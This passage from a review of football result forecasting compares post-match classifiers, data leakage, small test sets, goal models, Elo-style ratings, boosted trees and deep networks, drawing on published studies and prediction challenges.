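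The detailed results confirm the lower figure, with 256 correct out of 380 matches, or 67.4 percent. Apart from the team names and two measures of past home wins, all the inputs were counts from the match itself: shots, shots on target, corners, fouls and cards. The test was otherwise sound. It covered all three outcomes, and the researchers trained the network on earlier seasons and tested it on the last one, 2022–23. The network found 34 of the 87 draws, far more than pre-match models usually do. Always picking the home side would have been right in 48.4 percent of these matches, so the statistics of the finished match added 19 percentage points. The network still got about a third of the results wrong, because teams often win with fewer shots than their opponents.

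An even higher figure, 86.7 percent on three outcomes, comes from the 64 matches of the 2022 World Cup. Luo, Quan and Cao (2025), in *Predicting football match outcomes*, gave a neural network 22 statistics for each team in each match, including goals scored and goals conceded. A rule that compared those two numbers would be right every time, but the network got 12 of the 128 team records wrong.

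The test was also small. The 86.7 percent is 26 correct out of 30 records, so its standard error is about six points. The records were split at random, with the two teams in a match treated separately, so one team's record could be in the training data while its opponent's, with the same goals reversed, was in the test data. Because the network classified each team's result separately, its outputs could contradict each other. For Argentina's defeat by Saudi Arabia, it gave Argentina a loss and Saudi Arabia a draw.

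Castellano, Pinedo-Jauregi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Locomotor Performance Predict the Final Result of a Football Match?*, used only running data, from two seasons of the top two Spanish divisions. Their inputs were the distances each team covered per minute over the whole match, in total and at high speed, with and without the ball. The model was right for 76.8 percent of teams, but it only had to choose between a win and a loss because draws had been removed. The size of the test set implies that about 30 percent of the original records were draws. If these were put back, a model that never picked a draw would be right about 54 percent of the time, which is no better than a good pre-match forecast. The paper also doesn't say whether the 30 percent of records used for testing came from later matches than the rest.

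*An explainable machine learning analysis of technical and tactical indicators* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest of these figures and is the clearest about its purpose, describing its work on the 2024 Chinese Super League as post-match analysis. The inputs included each team's xG (the rating of its chances) from the match itself. Seven methods, each tuned in two ways, were tested on predicting a win, draw or loss in 48 matches. The best of the fourteen versions was right 29 times, or 60.4 percent, and the worst 18 times. The standard error is seven percentage points, and picking the best of fourteen versions tends to inflate the result, so 60.4 percent is not clearly above what pre-match models achieve.

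### What post-match classifiers are good for

When coaches and analysts review matches, they can use a post-match classifier to see which actions are associated with winning. Chen and colleagues found that xG affected their model's output more than any other input. Home sides won 71.2 percent of matches in which their xG exceeded their opponents' by more than about 0.58, and 27.2 percent of the others. They suggest that if a team had much better chances and still failed to win, analysts should look at its finishing and at the opposing goalkeeper. Castellano and colleagues found that winning teams tended to cover more ground per minute without the ball, but that high-speed running without the ball was associated with losing. They suggest that this running may be a sign of a disorganised defence, with players rushing back into position.

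These are associations, and acting on some of them would be a mistake. In the Chinese data, home sides won 53.2 percent of the matches in which they had at least as many yellow cards as their opponents and 36.4 percent of those in which they had fewer, but this does not show that getting more cards helps a team win.

Match statistics are often a result of the score. In the German matches that Klemp and colleagues studied, weaker teams tended to make more clearances, yet teams that cleared the ball more also scored more in the same half. This is probably because teams fall back to defend once they lead. Klemp and colleagues recommend dividing matches into stretches with the same score before comparing the teams, and allowing for each team's strength before the match.

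A statistic that is correlated with winning can still be useful in a forecast if it comes from earlier matches. Pitcan, for example, built a model that rated Serie A teams by their shots on target in past matches. It was right in 52.9 percent of the test matches, compared with 53.4 percent for the model based on goals. Shots from the match itself are much more informative about the result, but they aren't available before kick-off.

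### Leakage and how to test for it

Leakage is harder to spot than the open use of match statistics, because each input may have a harmless name. It usually comes from averages that include the match itself, ratings from the end of the season, or tests that mix up the order of matches. Suppose a home side has scored one goal in each of its last four matches and then wins 4–0. Its average before the match is 1.0 goals. A five-match average calculated after the result is 1.6, which gives the model information about the score it is meant to forecast.

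Researchers often mix up the order of matches because shuffling data is standard practice in other fields. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher shuffles the data, divides it into, say, ten parts, and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. A football model may therefore use results from April to forecast a match from the previous October, when nobody yet knew how good a newly promoted team was. Bunker and Susnjak found this fault in several of the studies they reviewed and warn that it may have affected the accuracies. The size of the effect varies. They report that Delen and colleagues' model of American college football was right 86 percent of the time under cross-validation and 82.9 percent when tested on a later season. With only 244 matches in the dataset, that gap could be due to chance.

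Walk-forward testing avoids the problem by working as a real forecaster would have to. The researcher picks a date, fits the model only on matches before it and forecasts the next ones. The date then moves forward, the new results join the training data, and the process repeats. Pitcan moved the date two weeks at a time. Choosing settings can also leak information, because trying many versions on the test matches and reporting the best one uses the results of those matches. Pitcan therefore fixed all settings on the seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19 and scored the later seasons only once.

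Testing a model in date order is necessary but not sufficient to show that it can predict results. Bendiaf and colleagues' network passed such a test, but it was still a post-match classifier because its inputs came from the test-season matches themselves.

In an audit of Pitcan's program, people who had not written the code deliberately put a one-line error into the boundary between past and future matches. Such an error can be as small as selecting matches "up to" a date instead of "before" it. The error improved the goal model's RPS by 0.0123, more than a third of the model's entire genuine advantage over the base rates. Without the error, the model had an RPS of 0.1972, clearly worse than the closing odds at 0.1905, but with it the model would have scored about 0.185 and appeared to beat the market.

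A jump that large is a warning sign, since genuine improvements in football forecasting are usually much smaller. Automatic checks may not catch the error. The auditors found that two of the program's own tests checked nothing useful, and one of them passed even on a version with a deliberate leak.

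## How many matches, and over how many seasons

Researchers train a model on one set of past matches and measure its accuracy on another. The number and age of the training matches affect how good the model's forecasts are. The number of test matches affects only how far luck can move the measured accuracy from its long-run value, and adding training matches does not reduce that effect.

The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge gave entrants 216,743 past matches to learn from but only 206 future matches to forecast. Bunker and Susnjak list three of its models, with accuracies of 52.4, 51.9 and 51.5 percent, or 108, 107 and 106 correct forecasts. The standard error of each accuracy is 3.5 percentage points.

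### How small tests produce high accuracies

One of the higher accuracy figures in the literature comes from a single club. *Predicting football results using Bayesian nets and other machine learning techniques* (Joseph, Fenton and Neil, 2006) tested a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a table of probabilities for each. An expert had built it for the English club Tottenham Hotspur at the start of the 1995–96 season. Its inputs were the venue, the quality of the opponent, whether three particular players were in the team and whether a fourth played in midfield. The expert set all the probabilities by judgement, so the network needed no training matches.

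The network was right in 45 of Tottenham's 76 league matches over two seasons, or 59.2 percent. The standard error is 5.6 points, so its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from 48 to 70 percent. Its accuracy rose from 52.6 percent (20 of 38) in the first season to 65.8 percent (25 of 38) in the second with no change to the model, a difference that luck could easily produce.

Picking the best of several results makes this worse. Suppose ten research groups each have a model with a long-run accuracy of 53 percent, and each tests it on a different set of matches. On average, the highest of the ten results will be about 1.54 standard errors too high:

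| Test matches per group | Standard error | Highest of ten results, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 5.7 points | 61.8% |
| 218 | 3.4 points | 58.2% |
| 380 | 2.6 points | 56.9% |
| 2,660 | 1.0 point | 54.5% |

If only the most successful group publishes, readers see an accuracy of 62 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 53 percent. Selecting the best model within a single study has a smaller effect, because all the models are tested on the same matches and luck affects their scores in similar ways. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large, but on 76 matches it would still raise the reported accuracy from 53 percent to about 57 percent.

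Hucaljuk and Rakipović's study of the Champions League left a lot of room for such selection. According to Bunker and Susnjak, it split 96 matches from six rounds into training and test rounds in three ways, and tried six methods with two sets of inputs. That allows up to 36 results, on test sets of 48, 32 or 16 matches. The best method reached 68 percent accuracy, with a standard error of between 7 and 12 points depending on the test set.

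Pitcan returned to the 2018 study of Serie A, whose classifiers were too close together to rank, and found further problems. The study reported a test set of 320 matches, but its two tables of forecasts against results each add up to 218, with no explanation for the difference. Both tables were labelled with the same method's name, but one belonged to a different method. That table showed 114 correct forecasts and the other showed 111, so the two methods were three matches apart. Pitcan had also compared form over the last five matches with form over the last seven. The longer window helped some classifiers and hurt others, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise.

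### Why extra training matches soon stop helping

A model trained on too few matches can predict badly. Joseph and colleagues also trained four machine-learning methods on Tottenham's results, with 30 inputs that included whether each of 28 players started. One was a nearest-neighbour method, which forecasts a match from the three most similar matches in its training data. When tested on the same matches it was trained on, it got 37 of 38 right in each season. On new matches, it was right about 35 percent of the time. Always picking the most common result of the training period scored 38.5 percent, and none of the four methods clearly beat that. Cutting the inputs to the expert's short list did not solve the problem, because there were still too few matches to learn how much each input mattered.

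Models of whole leagues estimate far fewer numbers relative to their data. Pitcan's goal model gives each club one rating for attack and one for defence, which makes 40 ratings in a league of twenty clubs. Home advantage and the correction for low scores bring the total to 42, but one number is determined by the others, so the model has 41 to estimate. A single season provides 760 goal counts for estimating them.

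A single match is weak evidence of a team's strength. In *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches*, Heuer and Rubner (2012) compared strength with luck over sixteen Bundesliga seasons, defining a team's strength as its expected goal difference per match against the rest of the league. The standard deviation was 0.46 goals for strength and about 1.7 goals for luck in a single match. Averaging over 17 matches, half a German season, reduces the standard deviation of luck to 0.42 goals per match, still nearly as large as the spread in team strength.

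A forecaster can reduce the error by moving each estimate towards the league average. The typical error after N matches is then

√( 0.21 · d / (N + d) )

where 0.21 is the variance of team strength and d is the number of matches after which luck and real differences account for equal parts of the variation in the data. For goals, d is 11.1. For chances, which journalists at a German sports magazine counted in every match, it is only 5.3, because chances are more common than goals and teams differ little in how well they convert them. Ten matches of chances are therefore as informative as about 21 matches of goals. The formula gives these errors, in goals per match:

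| Matches played | Goals only | Chances only | Chances, this season and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 17 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 34 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Heuer and Rubner measured errors of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.19 after 17 matches, close to the formula's predictions. With chances alone, the first five matches reduce the error by 0.13 goals, while the last seventeen reduce it by 0.05. A previous season is about as informative as seven matches of the current one.

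Older seasons are less useful because teams change. Heuer and Rubner found that a team's strength hardly changed between the two halves of a season, apart from small fluctuations that lasted about seven matches, but the correlation between its strength in one season and the next was 0.87. If the correlation kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.5 after five years. Some clubs also have no recent history in the league. Only eight clubs played in all nineteen of Pitcan's Serie A seasons.

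### Pooling leagues

Data from other countries can show how often a given difference in strength leads to a home win, a draw or an away win, although they cannot show how strong a particular club is. *Dolores* (Constantinou, 2018) used the Challenge data, from 52 leagues in 35 countries, for this purpose. The model rates each team from results in its own league, then bases its forecast on how matches with a similar rating difference ended, in any league and any season. For example, Guadalajara against Tijuana in Mexico and Maccabi Haifa against Beitar Jerusalem in Israel had nearly the same rating difference, so both received the same forecast of 38 percent for a home win, 27 percent for a draw and 35 percent for an away win.

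The large pool of matches allowed Constantinou to divide rating differences into 42 levels, up from 28 in an earlier version. The pool's size matters most for very one-sided fixtures, which are rare. One level contained only 32 matches even with all the leagues combined, and a single league would have had hardly any. The model came second in the Challenge, with an RPS of 0.2083 (lower is better), which shows that one set of probabilities can serve many leagues. To measure how much accuracy the pooling added, one would have to train the same model on one league at a time and compare the results.

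Pooling leagues also changes the test, because some are harder to forecast than others. The RPS of Constantinou's model ranged from 0.187 in the Greek top division to 0.236 in the Scottish fourth tier. Rating differences between teams were on average 23.7 percent smaller in lower divisions than in top ones, so lower-division matches had fewer clear favourites.

This might explain the unusually low accuracy of 46.6 percent that *SoccerNet* (AlMulla, Islam and colleagues, 2023) attributes to a study by Elmiligi and colleagues. That study covered 52 leagues over 18 seasons, as did the Challenge data. Constantinou's model had an average RPS of 0.2112 across all 52 leagues, against 0.2002 in Serie A. In Pitcan's results, the goal model's RPS was 0.0346 better than the base-rate forecaster's, and its accuracy was 12.8 points higher. At that rate, the 0.011 difference in RPS between Serie A and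 the harder mix of leagues would lower accuracy by about four points, from Pitcan's 53.4 percent to a little over 49.

The mix of leagues therefore probably explains more than half of the gap, but not all of it. Constantinou's model was right in 51.5 percent of the Challenge matches, which came from 26 leagues. The sample is small, and the result is consistent with 49 percent accuracy. If home sides win about as often across the 52 leagues as they did in Serie A over nineteen seasons, always picking the home side would score 44 percent, and the data added very little to the accuracy of the 46.6 percent model. That model's inputs or method are the more likely cause of the remaining shortfall.

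### Match counts and accuracy across studies

If more data were the main route to better forecasts, larger studies should report higher accuracies. The three-way results in Bunker and Susnjak's review do not show this:

| Study | Matches in the data | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | 64 | 62.5% |
| Joseph and colleagues | 76 | 59.2% |
| Hucaljuk and Rakipović | 96 | 68% |
| Reed and O'Donoghue | 498 | 57.9% |
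| Danisik and colleagues | 1,520 | 52.5% |
| Tax and Joustra | 4,284 | 56.1% |
| Buursma | 4,590 | 55% |
| Three 2017 Challenge models | 216,743 | 51.5–52.4% |

The table leaves out Odachowski and Grekow's artificially balanced set of matches. The three smallest studies have the three highest accuracies, a pattern that luck and selective publication would produce. Among studies with more than 1,000 matches, size and accuracy have no clear relation. Both Dutch studies, by Tax and Joustra and by Buursma, used about a fiftieth as much data as the Challenge models and did better, but they forecast only the Dutch top division, where Constantinou's model had a lower error than in the average league.

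The table cannot show the effect of training size alone, because the studies also differ in their leagues, inputs and tests. The match counts usually combine training and test matches, and Reed and O'Donoghue's count probably includes rugby. AlMulla and colleagues list even higher accuracies, such as 98.6 percent on 35,000 matches, but that model's inputs included goals from the match it was predicting.

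A second Challenge in 2023 provided even more data, with 302,691 training matches and 714 to forecast. For their own models, described in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models* (Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky, 2024), the organisers considered three ways of grouping the training data: one season of a league at a time, all seasons of a league together, and all leagues and seasons together. Relatively simple methods were among the best performers, and the organisers concluded that building knowledge of football into the inputs was the key to success. Yeung et al. (2024), in *Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models*, trained on only the most recent five years and came 16th, with an RPS of 0.2195. The shorter history may not explain that result, because the entries also differed in their inputs and methods.

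### Giving old matches less weight

Instead of choosing a cut-off date, a forecaster can let the influence of a match fade with age. Pitcan multiplies each match's contribution to the fit by

w = e^(−ξt)

where t is the match's age in days and ξ sets how fast the weight falls. A high ξ follows changes in the teams quickly but relies on few matches, so the ratings are noisy. A low ξ gives steadier ratings that may be out of date. Pitcan tried a range of values on the seasons before the test period, and the lowest error came at ξ = 0.002. The weight then halves every 347 days.

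At that rate, a match keeps 48 percent of its original weight after one year, 23 percent after two and less than 3 percent after five. Even with an unlimited archive, 52 percent of the total weight would come from the past year and 89 percent from the past three. Most of Pitcan's nineteen seasons therefore had almost no direct influence on the latest ratings, which helps explain why the seasons added since the 2018 study improved accuracy so little. The long archive was still useful for choosing ξ and testing the model on thousands of matches.

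Weights can also fall too fast as matches get older. The 2018 study measured form over five matches, giving each match almost two-thirds less weight than the one after it, so the latest match had 63.6 percent of the total weight. Pitcan calculates that this average was only as reliable as a plain average of 2.1 matches. By the same measure, a half-life of 347 days is equivalent to about 100 equally weighted matches for a club that plays 38 a year.

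Time weighting also lets a model track changes that affect every team. As the home-win rate in Serie A fell from 47.5 to 40.2 percent, the ratio of home to away goals fell from 1.38 to 1.14. For two equal teams that average 2.7 goals between them, the independent Poisson model gives a 47 percent chance of a home win at the old ratio and 41 percent at the new one. A model that weighted all seasons equally would estimate a probability between the two and overstate home wins today.

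Using the old ratio instead of the new one would harm accuracy less than it would harm the probabilities. In a match between equal teams, the home side is the best pick under either ratio. The pick changes only when the visitors are slightly stronger, and in those matches the two sides' chances are close anyway. If team strengths varied as much as in Heuer and Rubner's German data, the old ratio would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

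### From the first match of a season to the last

Forecasts should improve during a season as results accumulate. *From Opening Day to Season's End* (Herrlich, 2026) tested this in six European leagues over two seasons. It trained four kinds of model on successively longer opening parts of each season, such as the first 7, 14, 21 and 28 rounds in Germany, and tested them on later matches. Performance improved most between the first part and the second, then levelled off. It levelled off slightly earlier in first divisions than in second divisions.

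However, the inputs included the half-time score, so the best models' accuracies of 72 to 78 percent are not pre-match figures. The improvement may have little to do with team strength, because each model started the season with no earlier matches and first had to learn how often a half-time lead turns into a win. The tests were also small. After 28 rounds, the Bundesliga has only 54 matches left, so an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of about six percentage points.

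The errors in Heuer and Rubner's data give a rough estimate of how much accuracy real pre-match forecasts gain during a season, assuming a home advantage of 0.3 goals and a bell-shaped spread of goal differences around the expected one. A forecaster who starts the season knowing nothing about the teams gains about three percentage points of accuracy from the first five matches and less than two more by the halfway point. A forecaster who already has last season's scoring chances starts more than three percentage points higher and gains only about 1.5 by halfway.

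A rise of 1.5 points is too small to detect in one season. To distinguish it from luck, a researcher would need about 9,000 test matches from the start of seasons and another 9,000 from the middle. This is a reason to be sceptical of published curves that climb steeply through a single season, unless the model began with no data from earlier seasons.

The early weeks are harder to predict for clubs that have just changed division. Pitcan's model gives a club with no matches in its training data the league's average ratings, and Constantinou's starts a club new to a division at zero, which is also the average. A promoted club is often weaker than average, so the first forecasts for it may be too optimistic. Constantinou used a match to help set the model's probabilities only if both clubs had already played 50 matches in that division, which takes more than a full season.

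## Changing the model, from goal models to deep networks

Most models for football results belong to one of four families. Goal models estimate how many goals each side will score. Rating systems estimate each team's strength and update the estimate after every match. Tree models learn rules from a table of inputs, which often includes ratings. Neural networks can learn their own descriptions of teams and players from match records. When models from different families use the same information to forecast the same matches, their accuracies usually differ by about a percentage point or less.

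### The Dixon–Coles goal model

The worked match took its expected goals, 1.5 for the home side and 1.2 for the away side, as given. A goal model estimates them from past scores. The usual reference is the one that the statisticians Dixon and Coles published in 1997. In Pitcan's version, each club has an attack rating α and a defence rating δ. When club h hosts club a, the expected goals of the home side (λ) and the away side (μ) are

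λ = e^(γ + α_h − δ_a)

μ = e^(α_a − δ_h)

where γ is the home advantage, the same for every club. Suppose γ is 0.30, which multiplies the home side's expected goals by 1.35. The home side has an attack of −0.02 and the visitors have 0.05, while both have a defence of −0.13. The exponents are then 0.30 − 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.41 and 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18, which give 1.5 and 1.2 goals. The home side is slightly the weaker team and is the favourite only because of the venue. (A defence of zero would hold an average visiting attack to one goal a match, so most defence ratings are a little below zero.)

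The Poisson distribution turns these averages into a probability for every score, and the low-score correction then adjusts four of them. The table uses ρ = −0.06, the value that Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted to club matches:

| Score (home–away) | Multiplier | Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 1.108 | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 0.910 | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 0.928 | 10.1% | 9.4% |
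| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 1.060 | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Each of the four scoreline probabilities moves by 0.73 percentage points, two up and two down, so the total stays at 100 percent. The chance of a home win falls from 44.1 to 43.4 percent, a draw rises from 25.5 to 26.9 percent, and an away win falls from 30.4 to 29.6 percent, so a home win is still the most likely result.

The ratings themselves come from maximum likelihood: a program looks for the values that make the past scores as probable as possible. It maximises

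Σ w · [ log τ + log P(x; λ) + log P(y; μ) ]

over all past matches, where x and y are the goals scored, P is the Poisson probability, τ is the low-score multiplier (1 for all other scores) and w is the weight that shrinks with a match's age. If a home side with 1.5 expected goals beat visitors with 1.2 by 3–1, the model gave that score a probability of 4.5 percent. A better attack rating that raised the 1.5 to 2.0 would make it 6.5 percent, but would also make the club's goalless matches less probable. The fitted rating is the best compromise over all the club's matches. Adding the same constant to every attack and defence rating would change nothing, so Pitcan requires the attack ratings to add up to zero.

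### An Elo rating and its update

A rating system needs no such search after each round of matches. The best known is Elo, which began in chess. In the version that Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted as a baseline, the home side gets a bonus of 100 points, and the three outcomes have chances in proportion to

home win: q_h = 10^((r_h + 100)/400)

away win: q_a = 10^(r_a/400)

draw: 0.8 · √(q_h · q_a)

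where r_h and r_a are the two ratings. If the home side has 1500 points and its visitors 1535, the chances are 42.5 percent for a home win, 28.2 for a draw and 29.3 for an away win, close to those of the goal model.

After the match, each rating changes by 35 times the gap between the actual score and the expected one, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. The home side's expected score is 0.425 + 0.282/2, or 0.566. A win raises its rating by 35 × (1 − 0.566) = 15 points, a draw lowers it by 2 and a defeat lowers it by 20. The visitors' rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the home side won and the fixture were immediately replayed, its chance of winning would rise from 42.5 to 45.8 percent.

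Later systems refine this update. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so the rating of a club with few recent matches changes more after each result. Pi-ratings, designed for football, give each club separate home and away ratings and update them using the gap between the actual and expected goal difference. They scale this error logarithmically, so a result four goals away from expectation counts only 2.3 times as much as one that is one goal away.

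### What trees and networks add

A tree model receives the match as a row of numbers, such as both clubs' ratings, their recent goal averages and the league's share of draws. A decision tree sorts the row with yes-or-no questions, such as whether one rating exceeds the other by a certain amount, and ends with a small adjustment for each outcome. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. The program adds up the adjustments for each outcome, raises e to the power of each total and rescales the results so that they sum to 100 percent. In the worked match, totals of 0.45, −0.10 and 0.08 would give 44.1, 25.4 and 30.5 percent.

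Hubáček (2024), in *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, trained boosted trees on pi-ratings, long-term records, results from the last five matches, a measure of each match's importance and several other groups of inputs, all calculated from past scores. The trees used the pi-ratings far more than any other group and the last five matches only occasionally. The RPS (lower is better) was 0.2067 with pi-ratings alone and 0.2055 with every input. Training a separate model for each league instead of one for all of them raised it to 0.2081, so splitting the data worsened the predictions more than removing every input except the pi-ratings.

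A recurrent network processes a team's past matches in order and updates a running summary after each one, much as a rating system does, but it learns the update rule from data. A graph network links teams or players that have met and bases each one's description partly on those of its neighbours, so a win counts for more against a team with strong results. Elo and Dixon–Coles already adjust for opponents, so a graph of teams adds little to them. A graph of players can also add information about who played and how they combined. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* forecasts a match from up to ten past matches for each of the 46 players in the two squads, or as many as 460 graphs.

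### Nine models on the same matches

To compare models fairly, Hubáček reprogrammed nine published ones and ran them on the same dataset of 52 leagues. The models saw only dates, team names and scores. Hubáček chose their settings using matches before July 2010, then tested the models on 91,155 later matches, leaving out the first five rounds of each season.

| Model | Type | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
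| Double Weibull | Goal model | 0.2103 | 48.60% |
| Bivariate Weibull | Goal model | 0.2105 | 48.60% |
| Bivariate Poisson | Goal model | 0.2103 | 48.58% |
| Double Poisson | Goal model | 0.2103 | 48.57% |
| Pi-ratings | Rating system | 0.2103 | 48.56% |
| Berrar ratings | Rating system | 0.2101 | 48.54% |
| Elo | Rating system | 0.2105 | 48.49% |
| Steph ratings | Rating system | 0.2114 | 48.26% |
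| Gaussian-OD ratings | Rating system | 0.2134 | 47.84% |

The first seven models differ in accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, or about 100 correct picks in 91,155 matches. All score below the mid fifties but close to the previous section's estimate of a little over 49 percent for this mix of leagues.

The models score alike because their forecasts are alike. The "double" goal models treat the two sides' goals as independent, the "bivariate" ones allow a link between them, and the Weibull models let goals vary more or less than the Poisson distribution does. With suitable settings, all four become the same double Poisson model. Hubáček measured the average difference between each pair of models' probabilities, where 0 means identical forecasts. The four goal models were 0.009 to 0.023 apart, the three best rating systems were 0.024 to 0.030 apart, and goal models differed from those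 rating systems by about 0.05. Rating systems did better in the first third of the season, probably because they adapt faster when squads change, and goal models were slightly ahead in the second half.

Hubáček's boosted trees did better than all nine, with an RPS of 0.2093 and an accuracy of 48.75 percent. Hubáček calls the margin considerable by the standards of recent work on score-based models, and the test was large enough that the margin is probably real. But it is only one more correct pick in about 670 matches, or roughly one every two seasons in a league of twenty clubs.

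Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, found the same pattern with a small neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a Poisson model. They used more than 14,000 matches from the top divisions of Germany, England, Spain, Italy and France, and forecast the goal difference. The log loss was 1.90 for the Poisson model, 1.91 for the network and 1.92 for the forest, with standard errors of about 0.01. A forecast that ignored the teams scored 2.08. The inputs averaged all of a club's other matches that season, including later ones, so these were not true pre-match forecasts. Comparing the models is still useful because all three had the same advantage.

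### The two Soccer Prediction Challenges

In a retrospective test, researchers can adjust a model after seeing its results. The Soccer Prediction Challenges of 2017 and 2023 prevented this by requiring forecasts before the matches took place. The 2017 entrants forecast the probabilities of the three outcomes for 206 matches, and the organisers ranked them by RPS. Bunker and colleagues list the main entries together with later attempts on the same database:

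| Model | Made | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with pi-ratings | Before the matches | 0.2063 | 52.4% |
| Bayesian network with pi-ratings | Before the matches | 0.2083 | 51.5% |
| Bradley–Terry and Poisson models | Before the matches | 0.2087 | 53.9% |
| Nearest neighbours with ratings | Before the matches | 0.2149 | 50.5% |
| Elo | Afterwards | 0.2035 | 51.5% |
| Boosted trees with Berrar ratings | Afterwards | 0.2054 | 51.9% |
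| TabNet with pi-ratings | Afterwards | 0.1956 | 55.8% |
| CatBoost with pi-ratings | Afterwards | 0.1925 | 55.8% |

Hubáček and colleagues entered the top-ranked trees. Berrar and colleagues, who organised the Challenge, describe their own nearest-neighbour model as the best overall, which does not fit these scores. The most accurate entry made 111 correct picks, compared with 108 for the trees, but came third by RPS. With 206 matches, neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better.

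The apparent gain in the last two rows needs to be tested on new matches. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees, and TabNet is a neural network for tables of data. An accuracy of 55.8 percent would be about 115 correct picks out of 206, seven more than Hubáček's trees had with the same kind of ratings. The results were already public, though, and the researchers behind the CatBoost model had compared several programs and rating systems. The size of the improvement is also a reason for caution. Changing the boosting program would have lowered the RPS by 0.0138, more than the organisers' best model in 2023 gained over a forecast that ignored the teams.

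The 2023 Challenge had two tasks for the same 714 matches: exact scores and outcome probabilities. Berrar and colleagues took part outside the competition, finished some of their models after the deadline, and ranked 28 sets of probabilities in all. Forecasts taken from betting odds came first. The organisers' models and baselines scored as follows:

| Forecast | RPS | Rank of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.2113 | 4 |
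| Nearest neighbours | 0.2117 | 6 |
| Ordinal forest, 18 inputs | 0.2150 | 13 |
| Naive Bayes, best 3 inputs | 0.2155 | 14 |
| Each team's share of wins, draws and defeats | 0.2199 | 21 |
| The league's base rates | 0.2238 | 24 |
| Naive Bayes, 18 inputs | 0.2689 | 28 |

The network, completed after the deadline, had six inputs and one hidden layer of three units. The nearest-neighbour model was even simpler. It based each English Premier League forecast on the 154 most similar past matches in that league. The two models differed by 0.0004. Judging by the variation in Pitcan's data, a gap between two forecasters over 714 matches has a standard error of about 0.002, so this difference is well within chance variation.

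A poor choice of model can still hurt predictions. Naive Bayes treats every input as separate evidence, so with 18 overlapping measures of form, it counted the same evidence many times and became overconfident. Its predictions were much worse than simply using the base rates. Cutting the inputs to three fixed most of the problem.

The exact-score task rewarded caution more than knowledge of the teams. The organisers judged forecasts by squared error in goals, which favours predicting the average score over the most likely one. Predicting each league's rounded average score for every match, such as 2–1 throughout the Premier League, came ninth of 26 with an error of 1.676. Picking the likeliest score from betting odds came fourteenth with 1.743. The best model, another nearest-neighbour version, had an error of 1.623.

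### Does a deep network do better?

The 2025 graph transformer is the strongest case for a more elaborate architecture. It averaged 52.19 percent accuracy, against 46.8 for a simple neural network, 47.3 for a recurrent network and 48.3 for a transformer adapted from online games. Its designers argue that earlier networks were too simple to represent how players interact. Their tests seem to support this. Accuracy fell to 50.1 percent when they removed the part that processes each player's direct links, and to 48.6 percent when they removed the player graph entirely.

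The model forecasts all three outcomes, and its designers trained it on the first 80 percent of each competition and tested it on the later matches. But the test set has only 389 matches. The main result is 203 correct picks, 15 more than the online-games transformer. If exactly one of the two models was right in a fifth of the matches, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about nine. The designers also chose the range of outputs that counts as a draw "empirically", but they describe no separate validation matches for doing this.

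The percentages also imply that the methods were not all tested on the same set of matches. The main model's results fit a test set with 157 home wins, 106 draws and 126 away wins. The results of two graph-based rivals fit a set with 92 draws, and those of the versions with other draw ranges fit a set with 80, the number the paper gives. Since draws are the hardest outcome to predict, accuracies from these sets are not directly comparable.

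The choice of baselines matters most, because the paper compares its model with other neural networks but not with a goal model, a rating system or betting odds. If the main test set had 157 home wins, always picking the home side would have scored 40.4 percent, and the graph transformer's 52.19 percent would be a gain of 11.8 percentage points. Pitcan's goal model gained 12.8 points over its own baseline in Serie A, so the graph transformer's result is no evidence of an advance on older methods. The two models were tested on different matches, so the comparison doesn't show that the goal model is better either.

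This may be partly because the network learned from only about 1,550 matches, mostly from a single season of five leagues. A fair test of deep learning would need many more seasons of player data. Bunker and colleagues call for a more thorough comparison of deep networks with other methods.

### Rating models in 2026

A gain reported in 2026 also depends on the baseline. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* describes a model that adjusts ratings for the margin of victory, how much a team dominated the match and changes between seasons. On Premier League matches, its Brier score was 4.04 percent better than that of standard Glicko-2. But the standard version had no home advantage, and adding one was among the improvements. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed home advantage from their Glicko model, its log loss rose by 0.0097,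 more than the 0.0075 difference between their model and Elo.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin's comparison has stronger baselines and a far larger test set of 311,152 club matches, from seasons that started in 2021 or later. They compared Elo and their modified Glicko with three goal models, which all took their expected goals from the same boosted trees with 52 inputs. One was a Markov model, in which a team's scoring rate depends on the current score. In this model, a side leading by one goal scores 20 percent less than usual, and its opponent scores about 20 percent more.

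| Model | RPS, domestic matches | RPS, international matches |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.2069 | 0.2162 |
| Independent Poisson | 0.2039 | 0.1964 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.2038 | 0.1965 |
| Markov | 0.2038 | 0.1963 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.2039 | 0.1914 |
| Average of Glicko and Markov | 0.2020 | 0.1910 |

In domestic matches, the modified Glicko and the goal models are practically tied. Teams do react to the score, but modelling this barely changes the forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of two different models helped more than choosing between the best single models, because the two models' errors partly cancel out. The RPS gain of 0.0018 would correspond to about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, based on the ratio between the two measures in Pitcan's results.

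### From 53.0 to 53.4 percent

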